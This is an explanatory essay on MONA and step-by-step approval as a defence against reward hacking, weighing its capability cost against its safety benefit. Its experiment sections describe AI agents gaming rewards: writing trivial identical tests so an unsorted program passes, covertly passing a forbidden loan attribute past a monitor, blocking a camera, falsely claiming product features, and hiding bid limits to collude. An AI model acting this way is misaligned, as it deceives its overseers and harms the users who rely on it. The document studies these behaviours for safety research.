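MONA relies on an evaluator's forecasts, so it should allow some steps of the kind that Covert's ban rejected. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small tasks, two with a language model and one on a grid. In the language-model tasks, the MONA agent and an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards, but only the ordinary agent learned how its first step affected its reward for the second.

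### Writing tests, then code

In the coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a simple programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program to solve it. The main reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests it passed, less a small penalty for length. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. This setup imitates a supervisor who relies on the agent for part of the evaluation.

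Gemini could already solve such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They trained it on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the missing check. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. Every test was valid and correct, and the program passed them all. Leaving out the sorting also saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016 points.

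The MONA agent simply sorted the list. Its reward for the program had no effect on how it learned to write tests, so it had no incentive to make them easy. In training it earned less reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The capability cost was therefore negative. (Farquhar and colleagues plot the scores without listing them.)

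Training on approval can produce better results than ordinary training because ordinary training maximises the measured reward, which may differ from the true value. Here the researchers deliberately left a flaw in the measure. They also chose problems that can be solved with strategies an evaluator would understand, since varied tests and a correct program look good at every step. MONA could therefore prevent a hack without ruling out an excellent plan that looked strange. The result doesn't show how much performance would be lost in a task that needs something like move 37.

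MONA also left one hack available. The agent could write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the memorised answers. This hack takes only one step, so limiting the agent to looking one step ahead doesn't remove the incentive.

### Loan decisions

The same model also decided on made-up loan applications under a rule against using one attribute of the applicant. It first rewrote each application to leave out that attribute, then decided from the rewrite alone. A monitor penalised any rewrite that mentioned the attribute. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of applications and the forbidden attribute in all of them. An agent that obeyed the rule could therefore be right about 70% of the time.

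The MONA agent reached roughly that level. The ordinary agent exceeded it without triggering the monitor, so it must have passed the attribute along in some hidden form. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the attribute in each application, which sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but not the MONA agent's.

Whether approval hurt performance here depends on what counts as good performance. The MONA agent agreed with the recorded decisions less often than the ordinary agent, by up to 30 percentage points. But the designers wanted decisions that ignored the hidden attribute, and by that standard the ordinary agent's extra accuracy was a fault. A developer who saw only the two accuracy figures and didn't know about the attribute would conclude that approval had made the agent much worse.

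The monitor's judgement seems to have mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of that judgement, which rewarded mentions of the attribute, but the ordinary agent still hid it. So although the task is a good test of cutting the link between later rewards and earlier steps, it is a poor test of an evaluator's foresight.

### A grid with a camera

The grid task, Camera Dropbox, tests foresight more directly. An agent on a four-by-four board is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn a second point. Moves can subtract at most 0.5 points per episode, so blocking the camera to get both boxes in raises the agent's score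 whenever it can manage it. The intended score, which the agent never sees, subtracts a point for the second box.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy under the intended score and used the value of each position under that policy as perfect approval. They added random noise to these values to imitate an evaluator with worse foresight. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one step, as in MONA, to the whole episode.

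With perfect approval, the agent that looked one step ahead did what the designers wanted, while agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance without any hacking. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

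Choosing the right horizon requires some idea of how many steps the hack takes. In a variant where the agent had to move up to three boxes to block the camera, it could safely look further ahead. Outside a toy problem, nobody would know the number of steps, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

Modeling a bad evaluator as random noise also understates the harm it can do, because noise raises the rating of a good step as often as it lowers it. The experts who disliked AlphaGo's shoulder hit shared a convention that counted against the whole class of moves, so their errors were not random. An evaluator with a consistent bias like theirs would reject such a step every time.

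### Learning the approval signal

Perfect approval came from the intended score, which designers of a real system usually can't write down. In March 2026 Heath tried replacing perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the difference between their estimates was the approval reward.

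| Training | Intended behaviour | Camera blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

Heath took the first two rows from data the original team had released. Only the last row is a new result, and it comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The learned-approval agent had an average true score of −0.363, while an agent that did nothing for 50 moves would score −0.5.

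Heath raises the possibility that poor training, given such a short run, explains both most of the loss and the absence of hacking. An agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to block a camera and then score twice. The tests also included noisy approval and deliberately misspecified approval, but Heath gives no separate figures for the misspecified version, and most settings had only one run.

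Even this weak agent behaved as intended more often than the ordinary agent. When the ordinary agent nearly always cheats, training with an almost useless evaluator can still look like an improvement.

### Rewarding steps or final answers

Researchers have compared step-level and outcome rewards on a larger scale in mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. On school-level word problems, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as giving feedback on each step, and needed less labelling. Correct reasoning, however, required feedback on each step or a model trained to imitate that feedback. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of many solutions as right or wrong and trained a verifier on the marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023)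 puts the gain at about 8% over a verifier trained on final answers.

Neither result measures the downside of requiring approval for each step. Lightman's verifier chose among finished solutions, so the model didn't need approval for one step before writing the next. The people marking the steps also judged whether each was correct, not whether it was promising. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which analyses when step labels are worth having, also defines them by correctness. In its example of an assistant that checks regulatory compliance, each case needs 12 step labels instead of one final verdict. A rule that required only that each step be correct would not have excluded any of the AI proofs in mathematics.

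By 2025 developers were also training reasoning models directly on outcomes, as DeepSeek did with R1. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes doesn't inherently take much more data than learning from step-by-step feedback, provided the data covers the relevant behaviour well enough.

Their method estimates the missing step rewards. Given many recorded attempts with only a total score for each, it looks for step rewards whose sums best match the totals, much as one could work out the prices in a shop from enough receipts that list the items but print only the total. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use these estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for a policy $\pi$ satisfies

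$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected score and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected score under the estimated step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded attempts, and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions under consideration. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. If the number of steps doubles and $C$ stays the same, keeping the same bound takes eight times as much data.

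The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the recorded attempts chose at random, and $\pi$ always takes the first option. If the state doesn't depend on earlier choices, $\pi$ takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so $C$ is 2, but it produces its full ten-step sequence 1,024 times as often. Researchers had thought that learning from outcomes depended on the ratio for full sequences, but Jia and colleagues proved that $C$ is enough.

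For a language model that reasons in writing, the advantage can disappear. The state then usually includes everything the model has written so far, so different routes never lead to the same state, and $C$ is 1,024 in this example too. Poor coverage also hurts learning from step rewards, so the comparison between step rewards and outcome rewards still holds, but both may need a lot of data.

The theorem also assumes that the recorded totals are the true rewards. That assumption fails in reward hacking, so the theorem doesn't establish that outcome rewards are safe. It does weaken the argument that step rewards make learning fundamentally easier. Jia and colleagues suspect that any gap seen in practice between the two kinds of reward comes from the algorithms. A developer who gives up outcome rewards for approval would need to justify that choice mainly by safety.

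### Step rewards computed from outcomes

Paying people to label every step is expensive, so developers often compute step rewards from final results. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on whether solutions reached the right answer, and uses the model's score for an unfinished solution to estimate the chance that the solution will end correctly. The method treats a large enough drop in the score after a step as a sign of an error. Jia and colleagues prove that a related quantity, the advantage, can serve as an ideal step reward if the final score is right. The advantage is the difference between the expected result after an action and the expected result of the policy's usual behaviour at that point.

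These rewards can reintroduce the coding hack, even though, like approval, they arrive at every step and estimate its later usefulness. Suppose the agent's program passes all its tests 60% of the time after it writes varied tests, and 99% of the time after it writes one trivial test ten times. A step reward computed from those results favours the trivial tests by 39 percentage points, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would learn to write them. A person asked whether ten identical tests are a useful start would see no reason to prefer them to varied ones.

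Farquhar and colleagues count a reward as approval in MONA only if it does not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action. They rank the permitted kinds of approval by risk. In the safest, the evaluator judges whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out anything they couldn't carry out. A less restrictive evaluator predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. The language-model experiments used approval of this kind.

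An evaluator could also use a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team. The evaluator would then approve more good steps, but might do so without knowing why they are expected to work. In the loan task, traders could notice the hidden attribute and correctly forecast a high score, leading the evaluator to approve the hack. Basing approval on simulated outcomes is riskier still, and basing it on real outcomes turns the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

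### How well people and models foresee results

Under MONA, the agent's performance depends on the evaluator's forecasts, and such forecasts can be measured in AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers with relevant backgrounds, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 difficult pairs about language models. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair.

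The majority of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. Choosing the best researcher on each topic after the answers were known raised the total to only 60%. The researchers also barely agreed with one another. Each matched their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

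With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%. They also had much less time than MONA would allow, but there is a limit to how much extra time is useful. In a separate set of unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used, researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. An evaluator who needed that long to make a good forecast might as well run the experiment and treat it as the step that needs approval.

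A specially trained model did better. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for finding related papers and trained it on 6,000 older pairs with known winners. It picked the winner in 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Without this training it scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. On the unpublished ideas, the trained system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs.

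MONA permits training on the past results of other people's experiments, because the agent being trained can't influence them. But nobody knows why the system rates one idea above another. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%. An agent that needed this system's approval would keep to ideas the system rates highly, which may not be ideas that any person understands.

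The agent might also learn to exploit the system's mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested 289 superficial features that could have misled the system, such as an idea's complexity. For 255 of them, accuracy stayed at 62% or more even when the feature favoured the losing idea. That is reassuring for ideas proposed by researchers, but none of the ideas tested came from an agent trained to get favourable forecasts from the system.

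Newer datasets test similar judgements. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on pairs drawn from 11,488 comparisons across 724 public leaderboards. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from conference submissions and uses reviewers' soundness ratings as the standard. A model can match these ratings without being able to predict which experiments will work.

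Safety research often has no measurable result to predict, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also uses expert opinion as the standard. Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time.

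The figure of 77% describes unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and requiring a wide gap between the scores raised it further. An approval process could also have evaluators discuss the steps and leave unranked any they remain unsure about. That would make the approvals more consistent, though evaluators may often be unsure about new steps.

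Some of the models' errors look easier to fix than a lack of judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how directly a proposal answered its question, although their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the best model wrote little and couldn't search the web.

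Greater general ability has not steadily improved models' scores. Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Still, no model came close to the researchers' score of 77%. *TASTE* was not designed to test whether the experts' choices would have led to better research.

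### Feedback before and after the consequences

Evaluators predict outcomes less accurately when the agent controls what they know. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. The customer wants a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the specifications. They trained one version of the assistant on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement. A larger language model played the customer in training.

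They then tested both versions on 200 people. True utility in the table is 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

| | Trained on ratings before consequences | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
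| Rating after learning the facts (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. On average, its customers would have been better off buying nothing. Judging in advance lowered true utility by 0.59 points, the largest such loss measured in these language-model experiments.

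But the loss came from an evaluator who was particularly badly placed to judge, a customer who couldn't see the specifications and had to trust the assistant they were rating. An evaluator with the product list could have caught the false claim before the sale, and MONA would allow such an evaluator. The false claim is also a single-step hack, which MONA leaves to other methods.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work and still prefer foresight for very capable systems. Hindsight is safe only if the agent can't manipulate how the consequences will look to the evaluator. It works well for the shopping assistant because nothing the assistant says can change a television's resolution, and because Liang and colleagues keep the simulation independent of what the assistant told the customer. In the loan task, the agent's summary influenced the simulated decision, and feedback based on the result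 taught the agent to hide the forbidden attribute.

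## How much capability the restriction costs

Experts called many of the steps in these cases mistakes, but researchers rarely measured how much capability the AI would have lost if those steps had been forbidden.

| Case | Doubtful step | Evaluator | Could someone have shown the reasons beforehand? | Checkable result? | Measured loss from forbidding the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, move 37 | Shoulder hit on the fifth line | Professional players | Mostly, as variations | Yes | None measured |
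| Chess, AlphaZero | Leaving a knight to be taken | Count of material | Partly, from the exposed king | Yes | None measured |
| Strassen's algorithm | A product with useless terms | Check for stray terms | Yes, with all seven products | Yes | 8 multiplications instead of 7 |
| Flip graphs | Making the algorithm longer | Count of multiplications | Yes, from a proof | Yes | None in most formats, up to 4% in the largest, partly from another change |
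| AlphaDev's sort | Leaving out a copy | Programmer reading line by line | Yes | Yes | None, since ordinary search finds it |
| Ramelteon synthesis | A backward step that simplifies nothing | One-step score | Yes, with the next reaction | Yes, in a laboratory | 13 reactions instead of 8 |
| AlphaChip | A macro out of line | Chip engineers | Yes | Yes | Disputed, perhaps none |
| Unit distance problem | Trying number fields of growing dimension | Mathematicians | Probably | Yes | None measured |
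| Avida | A mutation that cuts fitness by 9% | Current fitness | No | Yes | 0 of 20 runs reached EQU, against 13 of 20 |
| Language model writing code | Ten identical tests | Another language model | No, it was a hack | Yes, with better tests | Negative |

Only the Avida mutation passes all three parts of the test for a discovery that depends on an unapprovable step, and only for one starting point and runs of a fixed length. The evaluator was also a numerical score, which no argument could change.

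None of the cases with a human evaluator clearly shows that the restriction would have reduced capability. Fan Hui came round to move 37 during the game, and nobody has shown that playing P7 instead would have been much worse. The unit distance counterexample is less clear. Nobody has published a route to it that avoids the doubtful approach, but there is no evidence that an expert would have kept rejecting that approach after an explanation. For Strassen's products, the sorting shortcut and the ramelteon route, showing the evaluator the rest of the plan is enough to get the steps approved.

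This doesn't mean the restriction has no effect on capability. The test only covers whether a particular discovery was impossible without a refused step, but an agent can also lose a little at each of many steps that nobody would write about. A rule that lowered a Go program's win probability by two percentage points on every tenth move would produce no anecdotes, so estimating that kind of loss takes some arithmetic.

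### How small errors add up

Suppose the agent works under approval by ranking. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of a step $a$, meaning the value the agent would reach by taking $a$ and then continuing as well as possible. Let $\hat Q(a)$ be the evaluator's estimate of it, and suppose no estimate is off by more than $e$. The best step is $a^*$, but the evaluator gives the highest rating to $b$, so the agent takes $b$. Then

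$$Q(b)\;\ge\;\hat Q(b)-e\;\ge\;\hat Q(a^*)-e\;\ge\;Q(a^*)-2e$$

The middle inequality holds because the evaluator rated $b$ at least as high as $a^*$, and the other two hold because no estimate is off by more than $e$. A single choice therefore loses at most $2e$. With $e=0.01$, for example, the evaluator might rate steps worth 0.60 and 0.58 both at 0.59, and the agent might take the worse one.

Each such choice lowers the best achievable value by at most $2e$, so after $T$ steps the agent ends up at most $2eT$ below the value it could have reached. If $e$ is zero, the loss is zero, which is MONA's first theorem.

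Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit of this kind, $2e/(1-\gamma)$, for tasks that never end, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma=0.98$, the limit is $100e$, the same as for 50 undiscounted steps. They also warn that a small loss in discounted reward can hide a complete failure. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal 50 steps away, an agent that never reaches it loses only about 0.005 in discounted reward, measured from the start.

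The bound is very loose. With $T=50$ and $e=0.01$, it allows a loss of 1, the whole range of a win probability. An evaluator that was never more than one percentage point out would be extraordinarily good, yet the bound allows it to turn a certain win into a certain loss. For that to happen, the evaluator would have to underrate the best step by the full 0.01 and overrate by the same amount a rival that is exactly 0.02 worse, fifty times in a row. In many positions the best step leads by more than 0.02, so this evaluator will choose it. In others, several steps are equally good, and choosing any of them loses nothing.

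The bound also doesn't specify how large $e$ is. Singh and Yee point out that nobody can calculate $e$ in practice, because that would require knowing the true values. The size of $e$ probably grows with the length of the project. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet studied a planner who knows the rewards but has slightly wrong beliefs about how the world responds to each action. If those beliefs misplace at most a share $k$ of the probability at each step, then over $T$ steps the planner loses at most a fraction $kT$ of the largest total reward available. At $k=0.01$, the loss is up to 10% over 10 steps and up to 40% over 40 steps. An evaluator who forecasts by imagining what would happen next is in much the same position, since small errors about each response compound over a long forecast.

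MONA's second theorem sets a different limit on the loss. If the approval signal matches an expert's results, the loss can't exceed the gap between the expert's result and the best possible one, however many steps the agent takes. That gap is small in fields where experts are already close to the best possible result, but where people want an AI system because it might far surpass the experts, it could be most of what they hoped to gain.

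### A working estimate

A more realistic estimate multiplies the number of steps by the share of them that the evaluator misranks, and then by the average loss when that happens:

$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;T\times p\times d$$

If 10% of 40 steps are misranked and each misranked step loses 0.02 on average, the total loss is 0.08. If the value is a win probability, the restriction lowers it by eight percentage points. The three inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured all of them for a real project.

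*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players with the moves that Leela Zero, a superhuman program, would have played in the same positions. By the program's estimate, the professionals gave up an average of 3.49 percentage points of win probability per move. The illustrative numbers imply an average loss of 0.2 points per step, about one-seventeenth as much.

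At the professionals' rate, a player would lose 140 percentage points over 40 moves, which is more than the maximum of 100. This can happen because Leela Zero evaluates each position roughly as if strong players would finish the game, while in a real game the opponent also makes mistakes and the player regains points. The rate also comes from moves that players chose themselves in official matches. An evaluator who sees a proposed move and the reasons for it should do better.

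The spread of the losses may be more useful than the average. The median loss was 1.68 points, and a quarter of the moves lost 4.51 points or more. These figures imply that the worst quarter of the moves caused more than half of the total loss. If their errors follow the same pattern, evaluators would reduce the loss most by concentrating on the few steps where a lot is at stake. The working estimate can hide this because misranking one step out of 40 looks much better than misranking four. But if that one mistake loses 0.3, the total loss is nearly four times the 0.08 in the example.

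Professionals also got better, though not as soon as AlphaGo appeared. Shin and colleagues found little change in the 19 months when players could study only the moves of AlphaGo and its successors. The gap narrowed noticeably after October 2017, when open-source programs began to show players the win probability of each alternative and the predicted continuation. Players whose military service kept them from using these tools did not improve. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 professional moves and found that players made fewer and smaller errors once such a program was available. In the working estimate, this lowers both $p$ and $d$.

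However, Shin and colleagues saw the improvement mostly in the first 50 moves of a game, and saw none between moves 51 and 140. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) reports that in evenly balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while those of the engines tested seem to stay low. People apparently find it hardest to judge a move when its value depends on many other things on the board, and explanations have helped them least there. A long engineering project may be more like a middlegame than an opening in this respect.

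### How a veto changes the sum

Under approval by veto, the agent's own ranking decides among the steps that the evaluator doesn't reject, so most of the evaluator's misrankings cost nothing. In the working estimate, $p$ becomes the share of the agent's good choices that the evaluator wrongly rejects, and $d$ becomes the gap between the rejected step and the best one still allowed. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 1% of the choices and the gap is still 0.02, then 40 steps lose 0.008, a tenth of the loss under ranking. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

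Having alternatives can lower the loss further. Suppose the evaluator wrongly rejects 30% of good steps, and the agent has three equally good ones. If the rejections were independent, the evaluator would reject all three only 2.7% of the time. But people tend to reject steps for the same reason. The convention against shoulder hits on the fifth line ruled out every such move on the board, and Covert's ban closed every route through a lower score. When a veto removes a whole class of steps, the best one left may be much worse, and $d$ can then grow by more than $p$ has shrunk.

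This estimate also assumes the agent's ranking is good. An agent that learned its preferences from a flawed reward may prefer a hack, and a veto won't stop a hack that looks harmless.

### Why the cost might be prohibitive

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* puts the loss of capability far higher than any of these figures. Byrnes thinks an AI system powerful enough for safety to really matter might be unable to do anything significant under this kind of training. He calls the loss "potentially infinite".

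Byrnes's argument starts from how little such an agent has at stake. Even a lazy or disloyal employee knows that the boss will be there next week and that people will answer the emails they send. An agent trained this way has a stake only in how its next proposal would look in an audit. Byrnes compares it to someone who believes, every time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge at the Pearly Gates whether sending it would have been a good idea.

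Suppose an agent like this is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The question may be excellent, but the boss auditing the agent can recognise that only if she understands the current state of the design and a good deal of engineering and metallurgy. The agent has built up that understanding during work she took no part in. Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if she did it herself, unless the audits are so thorough that she repeats a large part of the work, in which case they may be impractical.

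Requests for information are harder still. In another of his examples, an agent working on laser sensors for cars says it is unsure about a safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The agent may already know the rule, but training rewards whatever the auditor likes, whether or not the stated reason is true. The auditor can check whether they would be unsure themselves, though their own uncertainty is a poor guide to what the agent knows. An agent trained this way learns to request information that an auditor would expect it to need, and may never ask for what it is missing.

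Byrnes argues that the auditor must also be able to pick out the one useful proposal among 1,000 or even 1,000,000 that look similar, because the agent doesn't care which proposal advances the project. Suppose an audit passes 99% of useful proposals and only 1% of useless ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is useful, about ten useless ones will also pass, so a proposal picked at random from those that pass has about a 9% chance of being the useful one. If only one in a million is useful, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

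This calculation assumes the agent's proposals are no better than random draws. Byrnes is writing about future systems that learn somewhat as a person does over a lifetime, by building a model of the world and planning with it. He says his conclusion may not apply to large language models. A language model trained on a great deal of engineering text will tend to propose the kind of question an engineer would ask, even before anyone audits it. Byrnes also thinks the cost may be zero or even negative for today's systems, and he worries that he missed good answers to his objections.

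The argument is weaker if the auditor can only veto steps. An agent with a stake in the airplane would choose the useful email itself, and the auditor would only have to judge it acceptable. But an agent gets that stake from being rewarded for results, and MONA removes that incentive.

Byrnes's prediction is compatible with MONA's second theorem, which guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the expert. The theorem assumes that approval correctly values each step from the exact state the project has reached, and Byrnes's auditor doesn't know that state.

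### Larger steps and later corrections

The auditor would have more context if each step were larger. Farquhar and colleagues advise using larger steps when the evaluator can still judge each step accurately. The agent could submit a complete design for the wing attachment, with its calculations and open questions, so that the proposal would include the reason for asking about the steel. Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, has suggested that if an agent's basic actions are as small as clicking a button, each step should contain perhaps a hundred of them.

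Using fewer, larger steps doesn't automatically reduce the loss. Grouping the 40 steps of the earlier example into eight groups of five still gives a loss of 0.08 if the evaluator misranks 10% of the groups and each mistake loses five times as much. Grouping helps only if the evaluator misranks less often, as happened with ramelteon, where the setback and the payoff fell within the same unit. Farquhar and colleagues also say that a step must stay safely smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous within it. They concede that this could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman agents, and that nobody knows how short the steps would have to be. Byrnes expects the loss of capability to be prohibitive for those same agents.

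Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that loads after a click, before rating the action. He thinks this is probably safe for an agent that uses a computer and would prevent many silly errors. It relaxes the rule that approval must come before any consequences by only one step. It would help less with the laser standard, because the downloaded document looks the same whether or not the agent already knew what was in it.

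Many wrong approvals are also easy to correct. In Shah's example, an agent is booking a table at a restaurant, and an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page. The agent can go back on the next step, and the overseer, who can see what has happened so far, is unlikely to repeat the mistake. If a booking takes 40 correct clicks and the overseer approves four wrong ones, the agent needs four more to go back, so it books the table in 48 clicks. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and he takes no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

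He was answering a question about fairly weak agents, not Byrnes's argument, and his reply covers only some of the possible errors. An overseer can often see and correct the result of a wrong approval, but a wrong rejection usually leaves no trace. If someone had stopped AlphaGo from playing at P10, the game would have continued with an ordinary-looking move, and nothing later on the board would have revealed the loss. Correction also comes too late for steps that can't be undone.

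The existing experiments can't show how much the restriction reduces capability. The pilot runs that Heath reports were too short to separate the effect of a poor evaluator from the effect of too little training.

### Gross cost and net cost

The bound and the working estimate both measure a gross cost, because they compare the restricted agent with an agent that always takes the best step. A real unrestricted agent takes the steps that its training rewarded, and some of those may be harmful. The capability cost is a net figure that compares what the restricted agent achieves with what this real agent achieves, so it can be much lower than the gross cost.

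Move 37 makes the restriction seem to sacrifice a lot of capability because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. When the reward is flawed, a high-scoring plan that the evaluator can't follow may be a discovery or a hack, and the evaluator rejects it either way. The net loss is therefore the value of the rejected discoveries minus the harm the other rejected plans would have done.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the strange, high-scoring plans are good and gain $G$ each, while the rest do harm $B$ each. Blocking one such plan then has an average net cost of

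$$qG-(1-q)B$$

Blocking strange plans neither helps nor hurts on average when $q=B/(G+B)$. If a bad plan loses as much as a good one gains, blocking helps when fewer than half of the strange plans are good. If a bad plan loses nine times as much, blocking helps when fewer than 90% are good. In Go, $q$ is close to 1, except in positions that the program misjudges. In the experiment where a language model wrote its own tests, the plan that MONA discouraged was a hack, so discouraging it was a net benefit.

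A developer who looks only at the measured reward will overestimate the net loss of capability, because the reward counts successful hacks as achievements. Farquhar and colleagues expect an agent trained with MONA to earn less reward than an ordinary one "almost by definition". To measure the net loss, the developer needs a better test that was not used in training, and many of the tasks that worry safety researchers have no such test.

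The net loss of capability also depends on whether the unrestricted agent would find the strange plan at all. Farquhar and colleagues built another test, which they left out of their main results, in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private spending limit, and each had the higher limit in half of the auctions. They could have colluded by letting the agent with the higher limit win each time for a penny. Ordinary training led them to try this, and in some runs they hid information about their limits in the opening bid, using 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. But the collusion never lasted, and the agents settled into bidding up to their limits. They did the same under MONA, so the restriction neither reduced capability nor prevented any lasting collusion in this test. The researchers think the collusion most likely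 failed to last because of a problem with the training set-up, so better training might have sustained it.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because those systems can still do only limited harm, and preventing it would offset little of the lost capability. They expect this to change once agents can hack their rewards in ways people can't detect or repair. Even then, Byrnes would expect a smaller safety benefit. He agrees that the method removes the incentive it targets, but he thinks a capable agent could still acquire dangerous goals during training and act on them later, so a developer might give up all that capability and still have an unsafe system.

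## Where the restriction costs almost nothing

In the working estimate, the loss from step-by-step approval is small if evaluators rarely misrank a step or if a misranked step matters little. The loss disappears if the agent can finish its search before anyone has to approve anything.

### Routine work

Coding agents provide the best data on routine work because their software records what users approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At the 97% rate, users wrongly reject at most 3% of requests, so over 40 steps, with a gap of 0.02 between the rejected step and the next best one, the loss is at most 0.024.

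But users may approve so much because they have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. If an evaluator approves everything, step-by-step approval doesn't reduce the AI's capability, but it doesn't add any safety either.

A model can do this job better than an inattentive person. In auto mode, a separate model checks the actions that could do real damage. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the testers' sessions. On 10,000 real actions by its own employees, Anthropic found that the checks blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. The agent then learns why and usually finds another way, so a wrong veto costs about one retry, or four retries per 1,000 harmless actions. The model still missed 17% of a small set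 of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. (Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers interrupt it less.)

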